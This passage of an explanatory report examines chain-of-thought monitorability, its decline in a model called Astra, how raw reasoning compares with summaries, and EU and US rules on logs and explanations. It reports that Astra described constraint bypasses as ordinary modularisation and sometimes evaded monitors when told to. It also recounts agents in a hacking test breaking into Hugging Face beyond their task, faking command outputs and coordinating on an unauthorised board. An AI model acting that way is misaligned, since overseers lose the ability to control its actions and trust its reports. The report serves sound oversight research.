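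Some of Astra's longer chains, though readable, were also less informative than Sol's. In one set of health questions, material added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of that material. Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the added material more often than Sol's did, so an examiner who read only the chain could have missed something the user was told.

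Another test used programming tasks that a model couldn't complete within the rules. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modularisation, which means dividing a program into separate parts. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. It calls the wording mildly euphemistic and consistent with more motivated reasoning, in which a model argues towards a conclusion it already favours. (Part of the gap on this test came from how the monitor drew the line between cheating and honest work.)

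Pachocki explains how such reasoning could arise without anyone grading the chain. A model may start out with thoughts that seem aligned with human values, but if training pushes it hard enough towards very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort those thoughts to fit the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. This counts against the view that a model has no reason to produce misleading reasoning when its chain is ungraded. Even with no incentive to deceive a monitor, the model may do better at its task by producing reasons to set those values aside. The resulting text would be easy to read, but an examiner might accept its faulty justification.

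When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, especially against monitors that saw only its chain of thought. However, it showed no ability to hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

### How much of the fall comes from the architecture?

The best evidence that Astra needs less text comes from the AI Security Institute. It gave models competition mathematics problems to solve without any written reasoning and estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times Sol's 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI notes that some of the tasks Astra can newly do without a chain of thought also left no room to reason in the answer or through tools.

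The cause of this increase is less certain. OpenAI's September report discusses a related change, the rise in Astra's control over its own reasoning. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, that control reached 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause this rise, and fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chains. Its statement about architecture covered only the rise in control, but The Stack reported it as if it covered the whole fall in monitorability.

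OpenAI's researchers have made that broader claim elsewhere. Gizmodo reports that Korbak attributed the fall to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". Pachocki said that the difficulties ahead would not depend on such changes. Both had access to results that outsiders lack. But the published tests don't compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that has no loop, so readers can't tell how much of the fall, if any, the loop caused.

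If the loop did contribute, it probably did so by helping Astra reason without text, since it adds computation before each token. In November, OpenAI reported that "some architectural changes" improve this ability in general, as does lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after it has learned to predict text. A network without a loop would therefore also get better at reasoning without text as it got better at prediction. In the same study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

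The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought and, according to Sify, warns against concluding that it explains Astra's less visible reasoning. Nobody has publicly confirmed that it does, but it would be equally premature to conclude that looping had no effect. OpenAI has acknowledged a limited use of looping and has measured a large fall in monitorability, but any figure for how much looping contributed to that fall would be a guess.

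Greater intelligence may not be the whole explanation. In OpenAI's earlier models, reinforcement learning reduced the model's control over its chain of thought, but in Astra control increased during that training. Something about the training or the model must have changed, and OpenAI was still investigating what when it released Astra. It had found that control over the chain and the ability to work without one rise together, but this doesn't show that either causes the other.

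What developers can do depends on the cause. If the loop caused much of the fall, they could agree to limit it and give up some efficiency. If the main cause is that stronger models need fewer written steps, there is no single design choice to reverse, and each new generation will probably leave examiners less to read, even if nobody rewards or penalises any part of the chain. OpenAI warned that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

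OpenAI has been looking for methods that don't depend on what the model writes. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, called for ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists monitoring alongside alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI is also studying monitors that read a network's activations, and training that encourages informative chains of thought without teaching concealment.

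Bakker and Anwar's proposed reward is an attempt at that sort of training. A model that left all its chains empty would earn nothing from it, so the model would have an incentive to write its reasoning down. But they haven't tested the method on a model that can do as much without text as Astra can.

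## What can examiners do with the full record, and what with a summary?

Most users of commercial reasoning models now see only a summary of the model's reasoning or none of it, but a few outside investigators have worked with raw chains of thought. Their work gives a fair idea of what examiners can do with the full text. Researchers know much less about what examiners lose when they have only a summary.

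### Who sees what today

Anthropic has come to show customers less of its models' reasoning. In October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full chain of thought, but Claude 4 models returned summaries, and the few customers who needed the full text had to ask the sales team. By 25 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returned the raw chain of thought, and the newest models returned no reasoning text at all unless the customer asked for a summary. A different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it. Customers still pay for every token of the hidden chain. If they ask a recent model to repeat its reasoning in its answer, it may refuse.

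OpenAI's programming interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a separate program, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026). *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) reported that Google also seemed to show summaries. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from Chinese developers, give access to the full text of their reasoning.

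| Model or developer | What users get | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 models and later, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Nothing by default, a summary on request | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary by default | November 2026 |
| OpenAI (programming interface) | A summary | August 2026 |
| Google | Apparently a summary | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | The full chain | May 2026 |
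| Kimi K2 Thinking | The full chain | December 2025 |

Outside evaluators can get more, but they have to negotiate for it. The UK's AI Security Institute read Astra's raw reasoning, and OpenAI gave investigators about 1,300 raw transcripts after the Hugging Face incident. Everyone else has to rely on published scores. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, promised that OpenAI would report monitorability for its new frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remained important to its safety strategy. They also released most of the test data, which other researchers can use on open models.

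### What reading the chain adds

The tests come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), which describes 13 evaluations in the same three categories that OpenAI later used on Astra. Intervention tests change the prompt, process tests cover which steps the model took, and outcome-property tests cover things researchers can establish independently, such as cheating. For the process tests, OpenAI chose problems with only a few valid solutions and had experts list the possible routes.

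The score is again g-mean². Intervention tests need an extra calculation, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model gives it in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 21 of 30 with it (the numbers are invented). The effect of the hint, and the share of hinted answers it accounts for, are

$$TE = p_1 - p_0 = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5, \qquad \frac{TE}{p_1} = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 71\%$$

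So the hint probably caused about 15 of the 21 answers, and it would be unfair to expect a monitor to find its influence in the other six.

Small effects can also be due to chance, which once caused a false alarm. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run, as if the model had learned to hide what it was doing. Guan and colleagues later found that many of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers. They now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether there is a real effect and the other 12 to measure it. With this correction, too few genuine cases remained late in training to give a score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) adds a further safeguard, testing whether the answer depends on the chain of thought.

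In almost every setting, OpenAI's monitors did much better when they read the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Giving a monitor more time to reason also helped more if it could read the chain of thought. There were exceptions, including a test of whether models tailor moral judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

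Korbak and colleagues mention that researchers have also used the text to identify models that only pretended to share their developers' goals, and to find flaws in their own tests by reading how models approached them.

### Paying for longer reasoning

OpenAI also found that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. This suggests a trade-off between a model's size and the length of its reasoning. A large model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can stay inside the network. A smaller model may reach the same answer by reasoning for longer, which leaves more of its work in the text.

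To test this, the researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by a factor of about a hundred, and compared models that were equally capable. A smaller model on a higher reasoning setting could generally match the capability of a large model on a low setting and be easier to monitor, but it cost more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax.

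In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters answers in 2,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion needs 30,000. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{10 \times 30{,}000}{100 \times 2{,}000} = 1.5$$

The developer pays 50% more for computing and gets fifteen times as much text to examine. The user may also wait longer. If the developer instead spent the extra money on longer reasoning by the large model, it would probably get slightly better answers but less monitorability.

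The evidence for this trade-off is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, one model didn't fit the trend, and the researchers measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming. But if the finding holds, a rule that required short reasoning would make examiners' work harder, even though each chain would take less time to read.

### Why complete faithfulness isn't necessary

A monitor can fail because the relevant information isn't in the chain of thought or because the monitor can't understand it. Guan and colleagues argue that avoiding these failures doesn't require the chain to record everything. Their example is a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The chain is incomplete, but any monitor that can supply that fact can follow the calculation. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

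This is convincing for steps that a reader can fill in, such as some arithmetic about the applicant's income that the bank's AI system skips. It doesn't help with a fact that the reader has no way to guess. If the system omits that the postcode was the deciding factor, the reviewer can't supply that fact, and the chain of reasoning will look just as complete without it.

A model may leave such a fact out of its chain of thought even when it needs the chain to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures in such cases under a modest standard that only requires a monitor to tell whether something was among the key factors behind an answer. This supports the caveat that Korbak and colleagues attached to their argument from necessity.

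### The agents' motives in the Hugging Face incident

The fullest public example of what examiners can learn from raw reasoning comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt learned during six days at OpenAI. They had 1,300 transcripts, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unauthorised message board.

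The agents' reasoning mostly suggested that they were trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers to their tasks. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way, and they had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed. But they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Someone who saw only the agents' actions might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers, and would have found it hard to explain why they kept going.

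The investigators had AI programs classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
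| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% seemed motivated mainly by interest in the scorer and about 30% by interest in solutions or other attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

The chains also recorded things the agents considered but didn't do. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that thought about alerting a human, and none did. An examiner who had only a list of actions would see that no agent alerted a human, but not that a few had considered it.

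In this case, the reasoning was in one respect more reliable than the record of actions. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked the output of some commands, apparently as small experiments. They showed little tendency to fake their chains of thought, and one agent confirmed in its reasoning that its fake output had worked. METR can't rule out that it missed subtler fakes.

All of this assumes that the written reasons are a fairly reliable guide to why a model acted. In the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues, removing the model's stated motive hardly changed what it did. The investigators could not run a similar test here because they had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

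### How the investigators handled the volume

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than thirty years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents searched the transcripts, counted things and picked out passages for people to read. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and made the important findings difficult to spot.

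Their summaries contained errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it didn't correct this problem and suggested that the first account might have been too harsh. People had to recognise the problem themselves.

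A more awkward difficulty was that about 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves running on Sol. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They substantially revised their report after receiving a much fuller set. To check that little was missing from this set, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

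The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. METR itself had earlier called for investigations that also look for causes in a model's training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Training was outside the scope of this investigation.

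### What summaries leave out or get wrong

The investigators could catch some of Sol's mistakes because they had the transcripts. Someone with only a commercial summary can't do this, and there is little research on how often such summaries mislead.

The best direct evidence comes from *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, whose researchers managed to recover some of Claude's hidden reasoning and compare it with the summaries that users saw. The hidden text was about five times as long. The researchers used AI programs to find summaries that might be misleading and then checked them by hand. They found several kinds of error:

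- A summary gave the answer too early, so that a calculation which led to the answer appeared only to confirm it, or a check looked like an independent derivation.
- A summary presented a value that the model had only tentatively recalled as definite, just before the point where the model worked it out.
- A summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about how to format the answer, and left out all the mathematics.

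In these cases, the summaries distort the model's reasoning as well as leaving parts of it out. An examiner who relied on them would be wrong about how sure the model was, or whether it had really checked its work. But the researchers went looking for bad examples, so these cases don't show how common the errors are.

In OpenAI's study, researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model could still see its original reasoning. Monitors did better when they also read the model's new chain of thought, especially if the original reasoning had been short. They gained less when they saw only its reply. OpenAI concluded that models aren't forthcoming in what they tell users but reveal more in their reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about summaries written by a separate model, because the monitors read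 the model's own reply. Young's comparison of chains with final answers has the same limitation.

None of these studies compares how well the same monitor detects misbehaviour in raw chains and in summaries of them. The monitor described earlier scores 0.72 by catching 80% of cheating and clearing 90% of honest work. If summaries leave out the revealing passage in a quarter of the cases it would have caught, it catches only 60% of cheating, and its score falls to 0.54 if it still clears 90% of honest work. A good summariser might lose much less, or even help by drawing attention to a passage the monitor would have missed. Nobody can say which of these outcomes is most likely until someone tests the summarisers that companies use.

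### How visible reasoning affects people

More text doesn't necessarily make people better at finding errors. Palod and colleagues showed people difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school and knew some of the science, but could rarely solve the problems themselves. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

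| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| A summary of the chain | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 53% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, since half the answers were wrong.)

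The full chain made people more willing to accept an answer. This helped when the answer was right, but people who saw the chain were no better at rejecting wrong answers than people who saw no reasoning. The summary made little difference in either direction. With only 200 judgements in each group, the four-point gap in overall accuracy between the chain and the summary could easily be due to chance.

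Arguments for and against the answer gave the most balanced result. Another model wrote these short texts afterwards, so they didn't record options the first model had considered. Still, the result suggests that a short account that includes the case against an answer may help a layperson more than a tidy argument or the full record.

Other experiments also found that people trust reasoning too readily. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew something important that the AI system didn't, and the researchers told them so. They followed its advice 77.3% of the time without seeing any reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted different kinds of error in reasoning. People found omissions the hardest to notice, and their trust depended mostly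 on whether they agreed with the conclusion. This makes it risky to rely on users to notice what a summary leaves out.

Organising the text better can help readers without cutting anything. *ReTrace* (2025), a very small study, tested two interactive displays that sort a chain of thought into its parts. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 of 18 with the displays, so the questions were too easy to reveal a difference. But one participant noticed only in a display that part of the reasoning was a check of the answer.

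All these readers were judging whether an answer was right, not looking for a hidden motive or a plan to cheat, and most weren't trained examiners. AI judges have trouble too, and those tested by Du and colleagues couldn't reliably pick out consequential steps. So an examiner needs more than the text. A full record is useful mainly because examiners can search it, count things in it, and return to it with new questions.

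### A summary for everyone, or a summary and a full record?

Under one arrangement, everyone, including outside examiners, gets only the summary, and the developer doesn't keep the full chain for long. Under the other, users get the summary, and the developer keeps the full chain for examiners. Both arrangements spare users pages of false starts and let the developer's own monitors read the chain while the system is running, as OpenAI's already do. The difference matters when someone later needs to check a summary or investigate an incident.

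With the full record, an outside evaluator can compare a random sample of summaries with the original reasoning. If one summary in twenty seriously misstates the reasoning, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A translator trained to write convincing proofs would need the same check. Without the record, the evaluator has nothing to compare the summaries with, however large the sample. Follow-up questions like those OpenAI tried also depend on having the original reasoning. The investigators who went to OpenAI at the end of July needed transcripts that were already more than two weeks old.

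Storage is a minor obstacle. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens, at four characters per token, they would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A service that answered 100 million questions a day with 5,000 tokens of reasoning each would produce about two terabytes a day. Storing that would cost something, but little compared with generating the text.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a chain of thought about a loan may repeat the applicant's bank details and speculate about their health or family. Keeping such records for years increases the amount of personal information that thieves could steal or employees could misuse. Removing personal details first would help, but it could also destroy evidence. For example, an examiner needs to see the applicant's postcode to check whether it counted against them. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping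 customers' chains of thought for a limited time, recording who opens them, and giving evaluators only a sample. The problem is much smaller for tests and for agents that a company uses internally. The Hugging Face transcripts came from a test, which made them easier to share than private conversations would have been.

Encryption lets someone store a record without being able to read it. With each response, Anthropic sends the customer an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software returns unchanged so that the model can continue from it. In principle, a customer such as the bank could store these copies and let an approved examiner have them decrypted after a complaint, but Anthropic doesn't offer examiners this service. Encryption alone also wouldn't keep the stored reasoning safe, because the researchers who compared Claude's summaries with its reasoning got past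 the protection.

Hiding the full text may also protect developers from distillation less than they hope. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that models can reconstruct detailed reasoning from a question and its answer, with or without a summary. Other models trained on these reconstructions improved more than those trained only on the answers and summaries. This weakens the claim that secrecy keeps rivals from copying a model's abilities, though publishing the raw chains could still do harm, since they might be even better training material.

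METR and Redwood worked on the developer's premises, under terms that let it redact what they published. A few evaluators working this way add very little to the risk of copying. But unless the law gives outsiders a right to the record, the developer still decides who gets in, which transcripts they see and how much they may publish.

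## What do laws and codes require?

In the European Union, a person affected by an automated decision can demand a short explanation they can understand, and an authority or court can demand the material behind it. None of the main EU rules expressly requires a model to simplify its reasoning or a developer to keep the full chain of thought. A voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models comes closest to giving a right to read the chain of thought.

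### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

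The leading judgment on what a company has to provide is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, though the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

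The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency claimed a trade secret and went to court, where it lost in 2019, but it gave CK nothing more. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency owed her. The expert listed:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
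- the ranges within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of other scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the agency to disclose this much.

The Court held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company must still explain its system, however complex it is.

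The judgment concerns credit scoring and doesn't mention chains of thought, but the same argument would apply to them. If the bank in the earlier loan example sent the applicant all 40,000 words of its system's reasoning and nothing else, it probably wouldn't have explained its decision.

The explanation has to be accurate as well as readable, because it must describe the method the company "actually applied". The Court said that if the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the "equal weighting" it had described, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real result. This is difficult for a bank that uses a language model, because the model's chain of thought may omit what drove the answer.

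One kind of explanation avoids this problem. The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. With a fixed formula, working this out is simple arithmetic. If an applicant scores 54, needs 60 and gets two points for each year at the same address, three more years would have been enough. With a language model, the bank would have to run both the real application and a changed version many times. Suppose the model refuses the real application in 62 of 100 runs, and a version with steadier income in 31 of 100 (all these numbers are invented). The bank could then say that a steadier income would have halved the chance of refusal, without relying on anything the model wrote about its reasons.

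### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's trade secret claim raised the question of who may see the material behind an explanation. The Court held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The Court rejected that rule because a member state can't decide the outcome of every case in advance.

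Developers who hide chains of thought to stop rivals from copying their models could make a similar claim. Under this judgment, a company that used the claim to withhold information the GDPR entitles the applicant to would still have to give it to the authority or the court. The GDPR also lets supervisory authorities obtain any information they need for their work.

Article 15 doesn't say how long a company must keep the reasoning behind a decision. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, so a company would have to keep its records for years for them to be useful in a dispute like hers.

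### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or help recruit staff. A provider is the company that puts such a system on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as a bank.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
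| 13 | Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly | Same dates |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control, usually for at least six months | Same dates |
| 86 | Deployers must explain the AI system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to the person affected | Unclear |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. It doesn't mention reasoning text. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

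Whether other high-risk systems must log their reasoning is therefore open to argument. An authority could argue that a model's written plan to evade a restriction is plainly relevant to risk. A bank could reply that the time, loan application, model version and result are enough to trace a decision. The bank's reading fits the word "events" more naturally, but it would allow a log that gives an examiner no idea why the system refused a loan.

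Technical standards might settle this, since the Act presumes that companies comply if they follow the official standards. But the standards are late, which is one reason for the postponement, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The limit to logs "under their control" also matters because most commercial models give a bank only a summary of their reasoning, or nothing, and the bank can't keep text it never receives. The amended Article 25, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider could use this to ask for the reasoning, but its case would be much stronger if Article 12 clearly required it.

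Article 13 is about whether deployers understand a system, and it doesn't prescribe how the system should reason. The provider's instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A model with a long and messy chain of thought could meet these requirements if the instructions were good enough.

Article 86 is closer to the GDPR right but covers more decisions, since it applies even when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output. The GDPR right can cover some of those cases too. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain only the "main elements" of the decision, so the deployer may simplify. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide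 the same right.

It is unclear whether Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, applies yet. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment, which entered into force six days earlier, moved them to the dates in the table. The Legal 500 describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that description the right may already apply. But the postponed sections include those that define a high-risk system, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right yet.

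If a system is already on the market by the new dates, the high-risk duties generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that makes no such change to its existing loan system might therefore never have to keep logs for it under the Act.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is meant for developers whose models could cause harm on a very large scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

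The Code is much more specific than the Act about reasoning text. Before releasing a model, signatories must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate it and give them adequate access, including access to its chains of thought and internal activations "as appropriate". After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought "if available", and the version with the fewest safety measures.

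The exceptions are fairly broad. A signatory can skip both kinds of outside access if the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. It can also release a model without outside evaluation if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code doesn't define "if available", so a developer might claim that the phrase covers only the chains of thought it has chosen to save.

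Evaluators who get access under the Code would have better terms than METR and Redwood had when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, although the Code wouldn't necessarily cover that kind of investigation. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, while METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI. If evaluators get access after a model's release, the developer may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases.

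The Code by Samwald and colleagues also requires signatories to tell the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, about important changes that affect risk. One example is a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans, and Astra's more compressed reasoning seems to fit it. The developer has to report such a change but does not have to reverse it.

The Code's glossary comes closest to asking for readable reasoning. Among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, it lists reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings' and legible by evaluators". This is only an example, and traces made easier to read but less faithful wouldn't fit it. The Code also asks signatories to describe the limits of their safety measures, for instance if training on examples of bad behaviour makes such behaviour harder to spot later. Training had that effect in OpenAI's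 experiment with a penalty for suspicious thoughts.

The Code is much weaker on keeping chains of thought. Signatories must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, and descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release. Neither rule mentions chains of thought. The five-year rule would probably cover transcripts that a developer collects while investigating an incident, but it doesn't stop the developer from deleting transcripts before anyone notices the incident.

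Signatories also have to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These may include "trajectories", but the Code doesn't say whether that means the reasoning as well as the actions. Five samples are also very few. If a revealing passage appears in 5% of runs, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

The AI Office can ask for more. When outside evaluators run tests, the Code bars the developer from storing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the tests, but evaluators may have to keep the record themselves.

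### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess their models, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Neither law appears to entitle evaluators to see a model's chains of thought, make developers preserve them, or require simpler reasoning.

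METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which is based on the EU Code and California's SB 53, includes "chain-of-thought transparency" among its safety measures. But the Code gives this as an example of a safety measure, so its inclusion in the framework isn't evidence that California requires it.

SB 53 offers a limited template for a preservation rule, since a developer that removes sensitive information from a published safety document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement covers the developer's own documents, not a model's reasoning, so for now the protection of chains of thought in these states seems to depend mostly on voluntary industry norms.

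### Meeting both duties

A bank can give the applicant a short explanation and keep a detailed record for an inspector. The GDPR requires what the bank tells the applicant to be concise, not what it stores, and the Court's solution for trade secrets depends on the authority seeing more than the applicant.

The duties conflict mainly over personal data. Under the GDPR, a company may not keep such data longer than it needs to, and the AI Act leaves that rule in place. The bank would struggle to justify storing the reasoning behind every loan for five years in case of a dispute like CK's. It could more easily justify keeping the reasoning for a shorter period for all applicants and for a longer one for those who complain.

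Applicants may also be able to see a stored record. The Court said CK could use her general right of access to obtain the credit profile the agency had created about her. A chain of thought that discusses an applicant's income or health also contains personal data, so the applicant could probably ask for at least those parts, subject to trade secrets and other people's rights. Such access would help applicants, but it would also give companies a reason to store as little reasoning as the law allows.

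Testing for discrimination creates a more direct conflict. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The 2026 amendment allows companies to use such data to find and correct bias, but they must not let other parties access the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An outside evaluator repeating the test later might therefore have the system's reasoning but not the data needed to show that it discriminated.
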